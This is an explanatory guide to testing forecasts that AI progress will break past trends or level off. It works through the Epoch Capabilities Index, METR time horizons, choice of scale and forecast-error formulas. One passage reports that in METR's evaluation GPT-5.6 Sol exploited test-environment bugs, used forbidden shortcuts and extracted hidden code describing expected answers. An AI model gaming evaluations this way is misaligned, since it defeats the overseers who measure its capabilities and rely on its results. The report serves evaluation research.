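# How to test forecasts that AI progress will break past historical trends and limits

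## Trends, ceilings and breaks: the concepts and the data

A trend is a rule that describes the past values of a series, such as a constant yearly gain or a constant doubling time. Forecasters extend the rule to predict later values. Their critics often accept the past data but dispute the rule. Some expect the series to reach a limit, and others expect it to grow faster than before. People have had this argument about human longevity and economic growth, and they are now having it about AI.

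Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a data series that gives each AI model a single score combining its results on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, which lists the work of the head of its capabilities tracking team. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

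Suppose three forecasters look at this record. The first expects the score to level off below 175. The second expects it to keep rising by 14 points a year, reaching 180 in September 2027. The third expects AI systems to take over so much AI research that the score rises by 25 points a year instead, reaching 191 by the same date. These forecasts will be easy to tell apart in a year, but in three months the two higher ones will differ by less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error on one model's score.

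The forecaster who expects levelling off has named a claimed ceiling, a value that this forecaster expects the series to approach but not pass. The forecaster who expects 25 points a year predicts an upward break, a lasting rise in the rate of growth. A single jump in the level, after which the old rate returns, is not an upward break. All of them are forecasting a frontier series, which records the best value reached up to each date and leaves out weaker models released in between.

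### Four growth curves

A series with a constant yearly gain adds the same amount every year. If a is the starting value, b the yearly gain and t the time in years, then

y(t) = a + b × t

Exponential growth multiplies the series by the same factor every year. The doubling time d, the time the series needs to double, stays the same throughout:

y(t) = a × 2^(t/d)

The doubling time equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, so a series that grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year doubles in about 6.9 years.

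A logistic curve starts out as exponential growth and then flattens towards a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the growth rate when the series is far below its ceiling, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the series reaches half its ceiling and the curve stops steepening.

Hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with the level. In its simplest form,

y(t) = C / (T − t)

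The growth rate at any moment is y/C, so it doubles whenever the level doubles. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at the date T. No real quantity can become infinite, so even when a hyperbola fits the data well, something will interrupt the pattern before T. The fit doesn't show what that will be.

The table shows all four curves, each starting at 10. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and the same early growth rate as the exponential curve. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 12.

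| Year | Constant gain of 5 a year | Exponential, doubling every 2 years | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Hyperbolic, infinite in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 31 | 15 |
| 6 | 40 | 80 | 47 | 20 |
| 8 | 50 | 160 | 64 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 320 | 78 | 60 |

In year 2 the exponential and logistic curves differ by only 2 units, so anyone measuring with an error of 10% could mistake one for the other. By year 6 the exponential has reached 80 and the logistic 47. The hyperbolic curve looks the least remarkable of the four for most of the decade. It takes six years to go from 10 to 20, three more to reach 40, and another eighteen months to reach 80.

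The choice of axis changes how these curves look. Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200.

| Curve | On an ordinary axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | Straight line | Rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | Bends upward | Straight line |
| Logistic | S-shape | Nearly straight at first, then bends over and flattens |
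| Hyperbolic | Almost flat, then almost vertical | Bends upward |

Analysts like the logarithmic axis because it makes departures from exponential growth easy to see. The curve bends downward when growth is slower than exponential and upward when it is faster. The same data can therefore "accelerate" on a linear axis but not on a logarithmic one.

### The vocabulary of statistical tests

Real data scatter around any curve, so a bend in a chart may be just noise. Statistical tests estimate how likely noise alone would be to produce a bend at least that large.

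A test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that we keep unless the data contradict it. For the ECI, the null hypothesis could be that the best score has risen by the same number of points each year since 2023.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as striking as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 series with a constant yearly gain and realistic noise, and 30 of them show a change of slope at least as large as the one in the real data. The p-value is then 0.03. The probability that the slope never changed is a different quantity and need not be 3%, because it also depends on how plausible a change was to begin with.

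The false-positive rate is how often a test reports a break or a ceiling where there is none. If a test reports a break in 50 of 1,000 simulated series that have no break, the rate is 5%.

Power is how often a test finds a break or ceiling when there is one. If an analyst adds a break of a certain size to 1,000 other series and the test finds 600 of them, its power against a break of that size is 60%. A power figure applies only to a particular effect size and amount of data. A test with low power will usually find no break whether or not there is one, so that result is very weak evidence for a sceptic's view.

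A test's false-positive rate and power together affect how far a reported break can be trusted. If 100 of 1,000 series contain a break, a test with 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate would find 60 of the real breaks and raise 45 false alarms among the other 900 series. Only 60 of the 105 reported breaks, or about 57%, would be real.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) deals with a different problem, which is that a more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better. It compares curves by their fit and charges each one for its parameters, the numbers that the analyst can adjust:

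BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

In this formula k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. Epoch AI draws its ECI trend lines through 23 frontier models, so each parameter adds ln(23), or about 3.1, to the BIC. A line with a bend needs two more parameters than a straight line (the date of the bend and the new slope), so it has to lower the fit term, −2 ln(L), by more than 6.3 to have the lower BIC.

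### How the ECI turns many benchmarks into one score

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score between 0% and 100%. A single benchmark makes a poor long-run series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A benchmark cannot separate a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one when both score 100%. A plot of a single benchmark over time will therefore show a ceiling that comes from the scoring system.

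Ho and colleagues devised the method behind the ECI to get around this. It borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

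A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

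A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses each model's best result on each benchmark. It now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every unknown.

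The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so the data cannot determine the scale's origin or the size of one unit. Epoch AI sets both by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It therefore warns that a score means nothing alone, but that gaps between models and changes in the slope over time are meaningful. The scale has no maximum, so a cap on scores cannot cause the ECI to level off.

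The fit does not use release dates. This matters for testing trends because a method that assumed steady progress would tend to produce it. The nearly straight line that the frontier models have followed since late 2024 is therefore a finding, as is the near-doubling of the slope that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

These are some of the values in the edition of 1 September 2026, which Epoch AI computed before it adopted the Bayesian model:

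| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. Values also change when Epoch AI adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol's value was 161.1 in this edition and 162 two weeks later.

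Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose a single number for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. GPT-6 Astra leads the general index, but on software engineering alone Epoch AI puts it at 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Developers can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates the score. The ECI is still probably the best single series for a broad claim about AI progress, but a forecast about coding should be tested on a series that measures coding.

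### How METR's time horizon turns success rates into a length of task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in units of time. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and notes how often it succeeds. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

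chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β is the steepness of the decline, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half.

Take an invented model with a horizon of 90 minutes and a β of 1. It succeeds on 90% of the tasks that take a person 10 minutes, on 50% of those that take 90 minutes, and on 10% of those that take 13.5 hours. Anyone who wants 80% reliability has to stay with tasks of about 22 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs, which may be a few minutes. (This logistic curve describes success across tasks of different lengths at one moment, and it implies nothing about whether progress over time will flatten.)

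METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. In the January figures, the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress.

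A more serious problem is that METR's current tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model cannot complete. Until it has longer tasks, its data cannot show whether the best models have levelled off, kept to the trend or pulled ahead of it.

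The two series are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. A constant yearly gain in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, and Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before it looks for changes of pace. Agreement between the two series is not independent confirmation, because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks that go into the ECI.

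### Forecasts about capabilities and forecasts about effects

Neither series measures AI's effects on the world. "The best ECI score will pass 180 by the end of 2027" is a forecast about AI's capabilities. "AI will double the rate of economic growth" and "AI will lengthen human life" are forecasts about its effects, and testing them requires data on economic output or mortality. Epoch AI notes that a linear rise in the ECI does not imply a linear rise in other things people care about. Curing a disease with the help of a more capable model, for example, also depends on laboratory work, clinical trials, regulators and doctors. The ECI could therefore stay on its trend while a forecast about medicine failed, and a break in the ECI would not by itself confirm a forecast of faster economic growth.

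Forecasts about effects can also take far longer to check. The 13 frontier models on Epoch AI's recent trend line all lie within 2.2 points of it, and the line rises 14 points a year. If the rate of progress doubled, the series would be 14 points above the old line after a year, a gap that should be visible without a statistical test.

Economic growth is much noisier relative to its trend. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year on average, and yearly growth typically varies by 2 percentage points around that average. To detect a lasting rise to 3%, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, an economist would need about 31 years of data after the change. A rise to 10% would be detectable within about a year, so bold forecasts of AI-driven growth are in this respect easier to test than modest ones.

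## Turning a forecast into a claim that data can refute

No data could refute the forecast "AI will soon speed up AI progress", because it gives no date and doesn't define progress or the speed that progress is supposed to exceed. To make it testable, a forecaster has to choose a data series, a scale, an old trend to beat, how far the data must depart from that trend and for how long, when to judge the forecast, and what result would refute it. The forecaster has to make these choices before the data come in, or supporters and sceptics can each pick a series that happens to fit their view.

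### Choosing the series

"AI progress" could mean the output of AI researchers or the capabilities of the models they build. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sets out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Its February 2026 version described a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which capabilities improve. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

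Reported productivity gains can be much larger than the estimated speedup in AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

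Two series that both measure task length can give different results. METR published a new time-horizon chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. OpenAI's figures for its own research work are far lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data like these that benchmarks exaggerate both the length of tasks AI can complete and how fast that length is growing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the human hours, whereas METR times people. Real research tasks are also messier than tasks with a clear pass mark, so a forecast could easily succeed on METR's series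 and fail on OpenAI's.

The forecaster also has to say whether unreleased models count. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one step up. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

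However, outsiders cannot check that higher figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on press accounts of the figure, such as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

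A claim that anyone can test needs a public data series, even though public models lag behind internal ones. The forecast can now read, "The best ECI score among publicly released models will soon rise faster."

### Choosing the scale

The choice of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to link their capability scores with METR's time horizons:

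horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the capability score on the paper's original scale, before Epoch AI converted it to ECI points. GPT-4's C of 1.60 gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5's C of 2.65 gives about 3 hours.

Suppose C rises by 0.55 a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models. The exponent then grows by 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, each year. This multiplies the horizon by e^2.03, or about 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every 4 months.

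GPT-5's ECI is 19% higher than GPT-4's, its C is 66% higher, and its time horizon, according to the formula, is 48 times as long. The two percentages are meaningless because the zero on both scales is arbitrary. Time horizon has a true zero, so 48 is a ratio of task lengths.

It is doubtful that this is also a ratio of capabilities. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was 1.3, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The second description seems much closer to what users experienced, but the measurements are consistent with both.

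Capability arguably has no natural unit. The spacing of the ECI scale comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve in capability. Under that assumption, going from 20% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 80%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another. IQ has the same problem, since the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by convention. If we also drop the assumption that all benchmarks share the same shape of curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

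The usual reply is that time and money do have natural units. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much. Changes in spending can also be interpreted without a theory of intelligence. For example, at list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

This reply works for forecasts about task lengths or spending. But it doesn't make hours a unit of capability, because how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR found that outside contractors took around ten times as long as its own engineers on tasks from METR's code. If slower people took ten times as long on every task, all horizons would be ten times longer and the doubling time would stay the same. If the multiple grew with task difficulty, the doubling time would change too. Spending isn't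 a unit of capability either, because it also depends on prices and budgets.

### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

A change of scale is order-preserving if it never swaps two models. It may stretch or squeeze the distances between them as much as it likes. Some conclusions hold under any such change:

- which of two models is more capable;
- whether a new model has set a record, and how long it has been since the last one;
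- the date on which the best models passed the level of a given older model;
- how many months one company is behind another.

The forecast "A publicly released model will surpass GPT-6 Astra by July 2027" can be tested without a unit of capability because it depends only on how the models rank. Rescaling the scores can change whether a claim about straight lines, exponentials, percentages or gradual acceleration is true, even if every model keeps its rank. It can even add or remove a ceiling, since the ECI has no maximum but the benchmark scores behind it stop at 100%.

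Claims about runaway growth are especially exposed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose to test for it by measuring an exponent p in

rate of improvement = a × capability^p

If p stays above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, but p depends on the scale used to measure capability. If a score C rises at a constant rate, its p is 0. For the same models, e^C has a p of 1, and 1/(K − C), where K is a value C has not yet reached, has a p of 2. All three scales rank the models identically, but only the last implies an explosion. Jafari and colleagues define their unit by reductions in a model's error on chosen benchmarks. This makes p measurable, but a p above 1 would depend as much on their choice of unit as on AI progress.

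A sudden break in a trend depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual bend does. If the rate of progress doubles overnight, any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio is still 2. In practice, analysts need many months of data on either side to estimate the slopes, so the ratio they measure still depends somewhat on the scale.

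The forecaster should also say what "twice as fast" means. At 14 ECI points a year, with the time horizon doubling every 5 points, the horizon grows about 7-fold in a year. Doubling the yearly gain to 28 points would cut the horizon's doubling time from 4.3 months to 2.1. Doubling the number of hours the horizon gains in a year would take only about 18 points. The worked forecast will use ECI points.

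### Choosing the old trend and the size of the departure

The period chosen as the old trend has a surprisingly large effect on the verdict. The ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but it rose about half as fast before the break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to progress between 2018 and 2024.

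A rough calculation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose Anthropic's models had been improving by 14 points a year and then sped up 1.9-fold, to about 27. According to Infobae, METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and how to establish such a share is a separate problem. On that estimate, AI would account for about 10 of the 13 extra points. Adding 10 points to the baseline of 14 gives 24, which is 1.7 times the old rate and below Anthropic's twofold threshold. With an older baseline of 7, the total is 17, which is 2.4 times the old rate and above the threshold. The older baseline is the ECI's rate before April 2024, which is only a stand-in for progress since 2018, but the example shows that two careful readers of the same evidence could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

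In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra has since said, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that the company appears to her to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

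Ho and colleagues' method reports an acceleration when the slope after a break is at least twice the slope before it. On the historical data the ratio was 1.95, so the method did not report an acceleration in 2024.

The number 2 has no special significance in either case. It is easy to explain, and a company may well want to take precautions before it is sure that the pace of progress has doubled. But a test of a forecast is meant to separate two predictions, so its cut-off should lie between them. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it could show that progress had sped up, but not whether the pace had more than doubled.

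In the worked example, the old trend predicts a gain of 14 points a year, and the forecaster expects AI to double that to 28. A cut-off of 21 points is halfway between the two. The forecast is now "The best ECI score among publicly released models will soon rise by at least 21 points a year, against 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026."

### False ceilings and false breaks

A series can bend because the measurement changed, even if the underlying trend did not. The simplest example is a saturated benchmark. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, and capability then rises by a steady 14 ECI points a year, the score will be 95% after one year and 99.7% after two. The yearly gain falls from 45 percentage points to 5, which looks like a slowdown in AI progress. Mistakes in the answer key also lower the ceiling, so if 8% of the official answers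 are wrong, a perfect model will level off at around 92%.

METR's tasks created a similar risk. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so the result on one of them changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. If every new model scored "at least 16 hours", a chart of the scores would appear to flatten no matter how fast the models were improving.

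METR has since replaced the suite. In the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, so the apparent limit at 16 hours came from the old tasks. The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

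New tasks can also produce a false break. Joining old values for older models to new values for recent ones would mix progress with the change of tasks. Such a change may have contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024. METR's earlier suite combined very short software tasks with longer ones that require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 98% per step this rises to 67%. Modest progress on single steps therefore looks like rapid progress once the longer tasks start to determine the score. Benchmark developers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at around that time, and those tests feed into the ECI, so the two series could share the same distortion. This explanation is unproven, but analysts could check it by running older and newer models on one fixed set of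 tasks to see whether the break remains.

The scoring rules matter too, as became clear when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On some tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under different treatments of this cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
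|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reliable in this range |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader could take 11.3 hours as a sign of a ceiling, or 270 hours as a sign of a large break from the trend. METR did not regard any of the estimates as robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was sensible for judging one model's risks, but because the conclusion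 relied on the trend, nobody could use it as evidence that the trend had held.

The harness, which is the software that gives a model its task and manages its memory, can also change the result. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 90% with a harness that the model's developer designed with extra memory features. Both scores would be genuine, and a customer might care more about the second, but a forecaster measuring a trend has to use the same harness throughout. The ECI uses each model's best result on each benchmark, so better harnesses can raise it even when the underlying models stay the same.

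### Choosing the duration, the date and the refuting result

An upward break has to last. Suppose one exceptional model raises the best score by 14 points in early 2027, and progress then returns to the old trend of 14 points a year. The gain for the year would be 28 points, the same as if the rate had doubled. To avoid counting a one-time jump as a break, the forecaster can require a gain of at least 21 points in each of two consecutive periods.

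Measurement error limits how short those periods can be. The 90% interval for a leading model's ECI is about 3.2 points either way. If the errors at the start and end of a period are independent, the gain is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. Over six months, the old trend predicts a gain of 7 points and the doubled rate predicts 14, so a cut-off halfway between them is only 3.5 points from each, less than the error. Over a year, the cut-off is 7 points from each, comfortably more than the error. Two one-year periods are therefore about the shortest workable test of a doubling. A forecast of a fivefold speed-up could be tested much sooner.

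The forecaster must also deal with the excuses in advance. Epoch AI may revise its benchmarks or its statistical model, so the judge should take all the scores from a single later edition. If the best models become too good for the available benchmarks, the scores will become too uncertain to settle anything, and the result should be "undecided". Companies might also keep their best models to themselves. Here the forecaster has to accept the loss, because the claim is about public models. The completed version reads:

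*In both 2027 and 2028, the best ECI score among publicly released models will rise by at least 21 points, against 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The judge will take all scores from the first edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes after 31 March 2029. A gain of less than 21 points in either year refutes the claim. If the 90% interval for either year's gain is wider than 14 points, the test is undecided.*

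If the best score is about 170 at the end of 2026, the old trend leads to 198 two years later and the doubled rate to 226. This test can't show whether AI caused the speed-up, as the original forecast also claimed it would. A gain of 28 points a year could come from a surge in computing power, and a gain of 14 could include a large contribution from AI if growth in computing power had slowed. A forecaster who wants to use that second possibility as a defence has to include a condition about computing power in the claim now.

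## Projecting the old trend and its margin of error

A gain of 21 ECI points in a year is evidence of an upward break only if the old trend would rarely produce a gain that large by chance. To find out, a forecaster projects the old trend and puts a prediction interval around it, the range in which the future value should fall with a stated probability if the trend holds. A good 90% interval contains the outcome nine times out of ten.

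### Why a fitted line looks too certain

The simplest way to get a range is to fit a straight line to the past values, measure how far they scatter around it, and extend a band of that width into the future. The ECI's values fall within 2.2 points of its recent trend line, so the band would be 4.4 points wide both next year and in 2036.

A margin of error based only on past scatter is too narrow. The line is fitted to pass as close as possible to the models already in the data, so it will usually fit them better than it fits later ones. The slope is also uncertain, and an error in it throws the projection off by more each year. If we estimate 14 points a year and the true rate is 13, the projection will be 1 point too high after one year and 10 points too high after ten. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several earlier studies that found intervals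 based on past scatter too narrow.

The straight line also makes a doubtful assumption about surprises. In the formula

y(t) = a + μ × t + e(t)

the noise e(t) is new each year. If one model lands 5 points above the line, the formula still expects the next one to land on the line. A random walk with drift works differently, because each value starts from the one before:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

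Here μ is the drift, or average yearly gain, and n(t) is that year's shock. In this model, a surprise gain of 5 points raises all later values by 5 points unless an opposite shock cancels it. This seems closer to how technology develops, since engineers build on the best existing design even if it arrived ahead of schedule. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

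### How forecast error grows

If shocks accumulate, the expected error can be calculated. Let m be the number of past yearly changes in the record, K the typical size of a yearly shock, and τ the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond derive

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date, and it would remain even if we knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate.

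The table gives the typical forecast error (the square root of the formula) as a multiple of one year's shock:

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from data up to a past date and checked against what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. At every possible date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's K so that they could pool the results.

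The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The model then fitted the errors well at nearly all 20 horizons, though some of that agreement is guaranteed because they chose the value to match those same errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data.

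Forecasts improved as the record got longer, up to 16 past changes, the most tested in detail. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this. Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, so a high rate of progress usually comes with a wide margin of error.

Solar panels show how wide the margin can be. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, with a typical yearly shock of 15%. Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

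Even these intervals may be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether to keep it in the test, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have done. A technology that improved for years and then became more expensive again could have been excluded. The 13 technologies they excluded include nuclear power, whose costs rose.

Projecting costs from the amount produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing, is usually about as accurate as projecting them from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

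### The ECI against its old trend

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the best ECI score rose before and after the trend's break in April 2024. It rose by about 8 points a year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and by about 15 a year after it (13 to 18). GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with a score of 127.6. The table extends both slopes to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

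| Starting point | Points a year | Projection for September 2026 | Range from the slope's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.6) | 8 | 147 | 142 to 154 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.6) | 15 | 164 | 159 to 171 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 15 | 166 | 164 to 169 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167, depending on which Epoch AI page one uses. That is about 20 points above the old line and at least 12 above the top of its range, while the newer line is off by at most 3 points. The newer line's success is a little less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated its slope using scores up to December 2025, so only the last nine months were a real forecast.

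These ranges allow for error in the slope but not for shocks that accumulate. Farmer and Lafond's method allows for both, and it makes it much less clear whether the old trend has held. Epoch AI's analysis includes models from 2021 and 2022, which the regular index leaves out. Over the nine quarters to March 2024, the best score rose by 9.6 points in one quarter with GPT-3.5, by 7.2 in another with GPT-4, and by 0.8 in the last. It did not rise in the other six. The average gain was about 2 points a quarter, which matches Epoch AI's slope, but the typical shock (the standard deviation of these gains) was 3.7 points.

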